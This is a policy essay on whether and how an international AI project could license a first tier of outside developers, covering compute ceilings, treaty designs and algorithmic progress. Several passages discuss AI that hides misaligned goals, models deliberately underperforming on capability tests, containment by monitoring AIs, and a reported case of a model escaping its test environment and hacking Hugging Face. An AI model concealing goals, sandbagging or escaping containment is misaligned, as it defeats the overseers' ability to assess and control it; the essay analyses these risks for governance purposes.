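# Licensing a first tier of vetted AI developers after an international monopoly

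## One international AI project, and who might build next

Several researchers have proposed giving a single international project the sole right to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Governments would found the project by treaty, fund it jointly and forbid everyone else, including companies, from training models as powerful as the ones it works on. The proposals differ on which countries should belong and how strict the ban should be. They include much less on whether outsiders might one day be allowed to build such models too, which of them would go first, and who would choose them. As of December 2026, neither such a project nor a scheme for licensing outsiders to build alongside it exists.

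### Why governments could police training

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. The finished weights are in effect the model, so a thief who copies them can run it. The usual measure of this work is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

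*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). At the same speed, those chips would need about two years for 10^24 operations and nearly two thousand years for 10^27. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at full capacity would perform 10^27 operations in about four months. Governments can look for the large buildings, heavy electricity use and tens of thousands of scarce chips that training on that scale requires.

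Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that a data centre of 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw. They believe intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. For smaller clusters, governments would have to rely instead on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. It also helps that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis observed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already track the size of their customers' training runs. A government could therefore order these companies to refuse the largest runs.

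Compute is only a rough measure of capability, though, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would, in a little over six years, achieve what takes 10^27 now. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the legal limit as algorithms improve, while Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that improves them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that either remedy would be permanent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they expect better algorithms to eventually put superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within reach of widely available hardware. If they are right, a monopoly based on compute limits will not last, and other developers may emerge whether or not anyone has planned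 for them.

### Why give one body the sole right

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1946 two American plans, the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, but the great powers never agreed to it. Rendall and colleagues place today's monopoly proposals in the same tradition and expect them to meet some of the same obstacles.

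Rendall and colleagues worry about the race that could develop between the United States and China without some form of cooperation. Each side might lose the race, or it might start a war. Both might also lose control of what they build, because safety work takes time and a competitor who skips it may finish first. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one then decides for everyone. A monopoly would remove the competitor, but Rendall and colleagues do not conclude that governments should create one. They think joint research on safety might succeed where more ambitious schemes fail.

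Much AI regulation relies on testing a model once it exists, which Hausenloy and colleagues consider too late for systems that may gain dangerous abilities during training. They want inspectors to watch the whole training process, with the power to abort it, and they see one closed facility as the way to make that possible. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), puts more weight on having time to pause. He argues that a developer with no close rival can stop for a few months when progress becomes alarmingly fast, without losing its lead. Its weights would also be easier to guard, and joint ownership would make it harder for one government to use the technology to dominate the rest.

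MacAskill warns that a single international project would concentrate power that somebody may abuse, create a slow and possibly incompetent bureaucracy, and innovate less than private firms. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single state that joined it, which makes it odd for states to want one. These drawbacks are also the obvious reasons to let other developers in later.

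Proposals for an international AI project differ on which countries would take part. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the comparison for a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western companies, and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. Scher and colleagues hold that no agreement can work without both the United States and China. A project that leaves out a leading AI power has a monopoly only among its members, and its later decisions about admitting other developers will depend partly on what that power is doing.

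### What the main designs allow other developers

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which alone could train models using more than 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Work on narrow systems, such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the training limit by mid-2025. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones.

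In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues respond to the worry that a single site would stifle research by allowing for up to nine laboratories that would coordinate with each other but choose their own research, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. All of these labs would belong to MAGIC. Countries could join the consortium and share its benefits, but the paper describes no way for a company or laboratory outside it to build advanced AI independently, either at the outset or later.

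Miotti (2025), one of the three, gives companies more room in *Taking control*, which keeps the ban above 10^24 FLOP and adds a lower, unspecified "danger threshold". Between the two limits, a company may train a model if it convinces a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. The burden of proof is on the company. Among the main designs, this comes closest to a licence, but permission would be available from the first day, alongside the monopoly, and to any number of companies. Miotti also admits that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. Another difficulty is that MAGIC sets the upper limit, so the monopolist would decide how much room its potential competitors have.

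Miotti also wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan in three phases, with three co-authors. Phase 0 aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, during which national regulators would license models over a certain size. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from wrecking the arrangement. In the paper's summary, Phase 2, "Flourishing", is a scientific programme to develop ways of measuring intelligence, engineering methods that make AI safe by design, and other groundwork for powerful AI under human control. The summary does not cover who would then build that AI, or in what order.

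MacAskill's draft goes furthest towards letting others build. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation countries founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought, the research group that published the draft, prefers that model to CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The draft is a work in progress, and MacAskill expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

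The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later, and so could very large companies, though without votes. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development. Votes would be allocated by ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%; the remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to release a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes, and MacAskill's outline (though not the treaty text) also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree.

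In the outline, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text allows exceptions. A member may train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The second condition matters because AI that improves AI could quickly erase the project's lead. MacAskill does not specify what an applicant must show or how many may have approval at once. His list of major decisions does not include these approvals, so on a plain reading a simple majority would settle each request, and the United States could grant or refuse it alone.

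The draft is also meant to be temporary, with definitive arrangements due within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions early, so he doesn't specify what those arrangements would be, including whether the monopoly would continue.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would begin with a ban on large training runs for everyone, rather than with a monopoly. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal for all parties. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions, even above the upper limit, based on a model's purpose, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but a developer's record would not earn it the right to train a general-purpose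 model. The halt could last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Later negotiators would have to decide what other developers may do once such a project exists.

### The missing step

Few people have studied how such agreements might end. Finke, who has, attributes this to early work naturally concentrating on the restrictions themselves. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. Most instead cover early withdrawal by a state.

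Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Relaxing the limits means raising the compute limit, probably in several steps, each of which would apply to every developer under the agreement. Finke also considers a global project as one possible condition for moving on, but assumes that everyone outside it stays under the original restrictions. Hardly anyone has written about an option between these two, in which a few developers go ahead of the rest.

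As an invented example of that step, suppose a treaty takes effect in 2030 and for five years only the project may train models above 10^26 FLOP. By 2035 its best model has been trained with 10^28 FLOP, and people have relied on its previous generation for two years without a serious accident. The member states set up a licensing body that vets applicants and can grant, renew or withdraw licences. Eleven companies and national laboratories apply. Each submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Each must also show how well it protects its model weights, on a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from security level 1 (SL1), enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states.

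Four of the eleven applicants become licensees. They form the first tier, the small group of vetted developers allowed to build before anyone else outside the project. They may train near-frontier models, which are somewhat less capable than the project's best, up to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling could instead limit what the models can do. The other seven applicants must wait for the general opening, which begins in 2040 when the licensing body publishes a standard. From then on, any developer that meets the standard may train near-frontier models.

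The dates and numbers could be different, and the member states could skip the middle stage by moving straight from the project to the published standard. They could also get stuck in the middle stage. By 2040 the four licensees would have customers, revenue and five years of close dealings with their regulators, and every new entrant would take business from them. The danger then is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the firms it regulates.

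## Whether and when to license a few developers first

In the invented example, the member states ended the project's five-year monopoly by licensing four outside developers. They could instead have kept the monopoly, set up more laboratories inside the project, or published a standard and admitted every developer that met it. Licensing a first tier is worthwhile only if it achieves something these alternatives do not and the member states pick the right moment.

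### Four choices

The freedom to pause, which MacAskill emphasises, is the best argument for keeping the monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a government-led project, describes how managers might use it. They would keep assessing whether they were on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and be ready to abandon rapid development if they were not. Staff would file reports at regular intervals and whenever compute passed a set threshold or a worrying capability appeared. Licensing an outside developer makes a pause harder, because that developer has to stop too. The monopoly is the wrong choice if its managers abuse their position, or if nobody outside is competent enough to notice their mistakes. It also fails if better algorithms let unlicensed groups train comparable models, since the ban then holds back only the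 developers who obey it.

Adding laboratories inside the project, as Hausenloy and colleagues would allow, is a cautious way to get more ideas. The laboratories could try different approaches to safety and check each other's work, while one security service guarded all the model weights and one board could halt all work. This is a good remedy if the monopoly's main fault is narrow research, but a poor one if it is concentrated power, because the people who might expose wrongdoing would depend on the wrongdoers for their budgets and jobs.

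Licensees would have their own money, staff and weights, and could contradict the project in public. With only a few licensees, the licensing body could put inspectors in each one and learn from early mistakes before writing rules for everyone. It could also withdraw a few licences more easily than reverse a decision to open development to everyone, although a developer that loses its licence keeps what it has learned. Licensing a first tier is a mistake if the new developers add more danger than their scrutiny of the project removes, which depends heavily on how many there are. It is also a mistake if the early licensees keep everyone else out.

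Opening the field to all developers at once would be fairer. Nobody would get a head start, officials would not have to choose between equally good applicants, and there would be no privileged group to lobby against newcomers. But the standard has to be written before developers are licensed, and in 2035 only the project would have recent experience of training such models. A standard based on one developer's experience may not suit others. If it were too weak, the licensing body would discover this from many developers at the same time.

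### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, comes closest to comparing these choices. It deals with the earlier decision of whether Western countries should merge their competing AGI projects into one while China stays outside. Much of the reasoning also applies to a monopoly considering whether to admit competitors.

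Merging the projects would remove the rivals that tempt a developer to neglect safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams within one project can race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition also gives developers reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build products that customers trust. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but China might pool its own in response, and bureaucracy might slow the merged project. A government that had merged its projects to beat China might find a pause harder to defend. Most of these worries about China would disappear if China belonged to the project.

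A single project has fewer systems to defend than several do, and more money to defend them. But it is also a more attractive target, and spies might go after it sooner. A very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because each additional employee and building is another way in. Governments could also provide strong security to several developers or require it of them. Forethought does not know whether merging projects would make theft less likely overall. Merging would probably do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China.

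Forethought favors licensing rival developers, and its deciding reason is that a monopoly would concentrate power. Without rivals, fewer people have both the expertise to detect malpractice and an incentive to expose it. The project also has less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world falls further behind. Insiders could more easily train models with secret loyalties to one person or faction, which raises the risk of a coup. Rules could require the project to share access and stay out of politics, but Forethought doubts that a project with enormous power would keep obeying them, and rival developers are harder to remove than rules.

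Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", though it says nobody should be very confident either way. It might change its mind if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain competing companies. Its conclusion also partly reflects its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Readers who think the chance is much higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for caution. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

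This argument favors separately owned developers over internal laboratories, but those developers may not need to train their own models. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with companies that adapt and sell them. It also suggests requiring the leader to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. In the invented example, outsiders could then buy a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, the same as the ceiling for licensees.

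A company that bought a model from the project would save the cost of training one. But it would inherit any secret loyalty or hidden flaw in that model, and it would learn little about how to build one itself. Member states that want an independent check on the project therefore have a reason to license training. If they mainly want cheaper and wider access to AI, they could share the project's models and do without a first tier.

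### Plan A and the objection to a small group

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, dozens of companies around the world then catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies would publish "everything but the model weights". The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that existing developers such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together.

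Kokotajlo rejects both monopoly and oligopoly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he objects to a world where a few chief executives, "or maybe one president", control vast numbers of brilliant AIs. Under Plan A, companies would catch up without anyone selecting them, because the leaders could no longer keep their methods secret and the deal would forbid an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that could follow once AI does AI research. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked. Plan A puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%.

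By Kokotajlo's standard, four licensees would be an oligopoly. But Plan A begins with many companies near the frontier, whereas five years of monopoly might leave few outsiders able to train such models. The project could help outsiders catch up by publishing its research before the licensing body invited applications. Secret developers could read it too, and the Plan A scenario acknowledges that a published breakthrough could help them greatly.

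*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) says that no rival to Plan A has been worked out as a scenario in nearly as much depth. That detail makes Plan A easier to criticise. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan includes no procedure for deciding what to allow, though it explains how governments would see each other's computing and could destroy it. The critic points to an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

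The critic thinks a treaty should replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival's sabotage without first knowing how they would settle disputes. The critic also suspects the gap is deliberate, since any voting rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China.

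One of the Plan A authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. Even without one, the author argued, open research and a credible threat against data centres would improve on the present situation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes a related point, describing the plan as highly iterative, with time for governments to learn and adjust. A sympathetic essay, *total research transparency would be nice*, is subtitled "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The critic answered the Plan A author that the lack of procedures would deter countries from signing. Radar can show that a nuclear missile is in the air, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

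On licensing, the critic's argument is stronger. The reply shows that Plan A could be better than no agreement, but a licensing body would face the 2031 dispute every time American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about an applicant, so it would need a voting rule from the start. China would be unlikely to accept the voting rule in MacAskill's draft treaty, which gives the United States a majority.

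Governments might also prefer not to license companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario argued that a government convinced that superintelligence was coming would take over its AI companies rather than leave the technology in private hands. In that case, most applicants for a first tier would be national laboratories.

### The case for staying closed

Some people would license no developers until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S, and the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues is one version of it.

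One strong reason to wait is that a good safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo warns in the 80,000 Hours interview that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Two years without a serious accident, as in the invented example, could therefore mean either that the project's model is safe or that it is still hiding its goals. A halt is also simpler to run, because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training large models, whereas a licensing body has to keep telling good safety cases from bad ones.

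The growth of computing power is another reason. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while the world's computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would go much faster than it would have in 2030. Kokotajlo's team anticipated part of this problem and wants the data centres built after the deal to be easy to destroy if it fails. Licensees would also need large data centres, so a first tier would add to the computing power available for an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed.

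Alexander argues that waiting is dangerous too. Treaties weaken over time. New START, for example, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Like Rendall and colleagues, Alexander worries that cheaper training will eventually make limits on compute unenforceable. Delay also postpones any help AI could give in preventing other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two.

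*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes Plan A as saying that the choice between it and a halt depends on two judgements. A halt is better if the treaty is likely to last and building more capable AI early on would do little for safety, or would create more risk than it removed. Plan A is better if the treaty is fragile and more capable AI would be safe and useful for research. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment even in ten years, but thinks huge numbers of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few. If they failed, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely.

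These arguments mostly concern the most capable systems, and licensees would train weaker ones. Member states could therefore stop work at the frontier and still grant licences below it, provided they knew how to contain the weaker models even if those models had the wrong goals. Plan A relies on such containment for AI at the level of top human experts. Alexander describes guarded data centres with too little bandwidth to smuggle out the weights, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the model does. He does not expect this to work against superintelligence. A licensee whose models worked very differently from the project's would also need new evidence that containment worked on those models.

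This makes it defensible to license a first tier before alignment is solved, but not urgent. The member states lose little by waiting if the treaty looks stable and the licensees would contribute little to safety research or to oversight of the project.

### How to judge the right moment

Finke proposes four tests for any condition that would relax an agreement on AI. The condition should track the real level of risk, even when companies try to meet its wording but ignore its purpose, or when someone wants to keep the restrictions for other reasons. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether the parties have met it. It should preserve sovereignty by giving a state a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. It should also have a precedent, because governments will trust it more if something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

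Accuracy matters most in Finke's ranking, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking rests on several assumptions. China and the NATO countries sign, and they take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. No country can switch off another's chips, so the main cost of cheating is a damaged reputation. With these assumptions, Finke grades seven kinds of condition:

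| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
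| Conditions left for later specification | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed date for ending the limits is easy to check, but it has no connection with how dangerous AI will be by then. Developers could also spend the final months preparing to expand. Counting accidents instead is unreliable, because years without accidents from weaker models are little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

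Only preparedness scores high on accuracy. Finke uses the word to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. But preparedness is hard to turn into a test. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Under a condition based on the first result, the model would have been judged safe too early.

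Since nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke would impose the limits immediately and set the conditions later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer two years before they agreed on binding cuts. The new organisation would propose conditions during the five-year first term, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to approve the conditions, even if that took the two-year extension, to guard against the organisation being too lax or too strict.

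A state could withdraw early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period might leave the parties unable to respond in time. Roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

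### Applying the tests to a first licence

A first licence lifts the limits for one developer, unlike the general increases in Finke's plan. This makes an error easier to contain but gives more people a motive to distort the evidence. Applicants will want to pass, and the project, which holds most of the data about how such models behave, would gain from keeping competitors out. The licensing condition can't be accurate if either the applicants or the project controls the assessment.

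Sovereignty is harder to protect than with a general rise, because a licence for one country's company may alarm its rivals. Giving every state a veto would reassure them, but a government that benefited from the monopoly could then keep it in place forever. The treaties Finke examined offer no precedent.

None of the proposals described so far includes a trigger for a first licence. The following one is an invented draft, and negotiators would have to settle the numbers. The licensing body could grant a first licence once all of these conditions held:

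1. Five years have passed since the treaty took effect.
2. For at least two years, the project has operated a model as capable as any that a licensee may train. Inspectors independent of the project have seen its full incident records and found no serious loss of control.
3. A panel with no members from the project or the applicants has published its reasons for believing that developers can contain models of this capability and prevent catastrophic misuse. The safeguards against misuse have survived 30 days of public attack.
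4. The licensing body has published an assessment of the likely effects on jobs and public order, with a plan for dealing with them.
5. Member states with two-thirds of the votes have approved. If they refuse, the monopoly continues for two years and they vote again. After a second refusal, keeping applicants out requires a two-thirds vote, and the other four conditions still apply.

The second condition refers to capability because compute alone would be misleading. Suppose the project trained its older model in 2033 with 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a licensee using 10^27 FLOP in 2035 could train a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2033. Two years without incident using the older model would be weak evidence of how the new one would behave.

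Even a model of equal capability might have concealed its goals throughout those two years, so the decision depends mostly on the panel's judgement. If the panel can't explain why containment would work, the first licence must be delayed until it can, regardless of the date.

The last condition departs from Finke's plan, under which a lasting disagreement could end the whole agreement and free every developer at once. Here, a lasting disagreement would end only a minority's ability to block licences, and the safety conditions would stay in force. In the invented example, the first vote would be in 2035 and the second in 2037. A state that lost the vote could still leave under a withdrawal clause like Finke's, and if that state were the United States or China, its departure could bring down the treaty. The first licence would therefore have to be modest enough for the losing side to tolerate.

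## What the licence lets a developer do

A first licence must specify how capable a licensee's models may be and what the licensee may do with them. In the invented example, the four licensees could train near-frontier models with up to 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the compute the project had used to train its best model. That limit is easy to define, but it would allow increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

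### Three ways to define near-frontier

The licensing body could limit training compute, limit what the finished models can do, or keep licensees a fixed time behind the project.

A compute ceiling is the easiest limit to apply, because a developer knows before starting a training run roughly how many operations it will take. MAGIC and the draft treaties set their limits this way. Inspectors can compare the training plan with the number of chips in the building and the hours they run. Chips might eventually do some of this checking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much compute a run used without exposing the developer's secrets.

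A compute ceiling doesn't stop developers from improving a model in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to newer methods that make a model more capable after training by having it do more computation when it answers. A licensee could also use one large model to generate training data for another and count only the compute used to train the second. The ceiling would therefore have to cover all the compute that went into a model, including any used to generate its training data.

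A capability ceiling addresses the danger more directly. The licensing body would choose tests of skills such as finding security flaws or designing AI experiments, and a licensee's model would have to score below a set level. But the developer would get the final scores only after paying for the training, when a model that is too capable would already exist. Developers can forecast overall performance fairly well from compute and data, but they find it much harder to predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

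AI companies normally want high scores, but the ceiling would give a licensee near the limit a reason to want low ones, and it could train its model to do badly on the tests. A model with the wrong goals might also hold back without being trained to. Testers would need enough access to retrain a copy of the model and see whether hidden skills emerged. They would also need a separate limit for each skill, because a ceiling on a combined score might block a model that is strong at mathematics and let through one that is better at hacking. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on a combined index and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering.

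With a fixed lag, licensees could build models as capable as the project's best from, say, two years earlier. Testers would compare the two models using the same tests, so a lag has most of the weaknesses of a capability ceiling. It also depends on the project honestly reporting its older model's capabilities, which it could understate to hold back competitors.

The bigger problem with a lag is that its effect depends on the project's pace. If the project paused for two years, the licensees could catch up completely. If it sped up, their limit would rise just as quickly two years later, even if the older model had turned out to be dangerous. The size of the gap would vary too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times more efficient each year, the combined increase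 is fifteenfold a year, and the tenfold gap in the invented example represents only ten months of progress. If the project stopped adding compute and relied on better algorithms, the same gap would represent just over two years.

A short lag might not restrict anyone much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that frontier performance became available on consumer hardware within a year. In that market, a licence with a one-year lag would have allowed little beyond what a hobbyist could already run at home. An international monopoly would slow this spread by keeping the best models closed, though cheaper training would speed it up.

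The three methods work better together. In a hypothetical scheme, the licensing body would choose as its reference an older project model that it had studied for two years. Licensees' models could match the reference on each dangerous skill but not exceed it. The limit would rise only when the licensing body chose a newer reference, so it would not change automatically if the project paused or sped up. A compute ceiling would serve as an early check, because inspectors can enforce it before anyone knows what a new model can do.

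### How quickly a compute ceiling loses force

Suppose algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, a ceiling of *C* operations allows a model that would have needed *C* × *g*^*t* operations at the start. With *g* = 3, the rate assumed earlier, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to 9 × 10^27 after two years and about 2.4 × 10^29 after five. A licensee could match the project's 2035 model, which took 10^28 FLOP, in about two years and one month without exceeding the ceiling. To keep the permitted capability constant, the licensing body would have to divide the ceiling by *g* every year, lowering it to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years.

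Nobody knows *g* very precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates of progress in efficiency. The one for training language models comes from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, so it doesn't cover progress since then. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts *g* between about 1.8 and 6.3 times a year.

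Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on how fast the lowest training compute used to reach each level of benchmark performance fell.

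MIRI's measure is especially relevant to licensees, who would mostly be catching up with what the project had already done. But it also includes any savings developers made by copying earlier models, which a licence could forbid. The table applies these estimates to the invented example.

| Value of *g* | What a 10^27 FLOP ceiling is worth after two years | Time to match the project's 2035 model |
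|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the 231-model estimate) | 3.2 × 10^27 | 4 years |
| 2.7 (its central value) | 7.3 × 10^27 | 2 years 4 months |
| 3 (the example above) | 9 × 10^27 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6.3 (fast end of the 231-model estimate) | 4 × 10^28 | 1 year 3 months |
| 16 (MIRI, low) | 2.6 × 10^29 | 10 months |
| 60 (MIRI, high) | 3.6 × 10^30 | 7 months |

The price of using models falls faster than *g*, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. That price depends on competition between sellers and cheaper hardware as well as on algorithms. The paper looked only at open models to control for competition, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and put the algorithmic part at about threefold a year.

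*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, compares this figure with two others: an Epoch AI estimate for training, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while the Epoch AI figure is for training them.

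A single value of *g* may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with the gain for very small models, which could be only about 20-fold. Many improvements help only at large scale, so the licensing body should measure *g* on runs near the ceiling. Progress is also uneven. At 2023 compute levels, the paper attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer.

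If the next big gain also comes from one invention, a ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule will be too strict before the invention and suddenly much too loose after it. The licensing body would do better to test each licensee's newest model against the reference model and lower the compute ceiling when the gap narrows. Licensees would dislike this because a sudden cut could leave them with expensive data centres they could not fully use.

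### Using, sharing and copying models

Permission to train a model need not include permission to use it, even inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in its announcement of a bill to require shutdown controls. A licence that covered only public release would not have applied to that test. Internal use therefore needs its own approval, with limits on which networks the model can reach and how many copies may run at once.

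The riskiest internal use is automating AI research, because it could increase *g*. A licensee whose models kept finding better algorithms could stay within its compute ceiling and still overtake the project. MacAskill's draft treaty makes exceptions only for models that are not gaining this ability. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the ban would stop a licensee from asking a model to fix a bug in its training code. A narrower rule could allow such help but require people to choose the experiments and approve every change to the training method.

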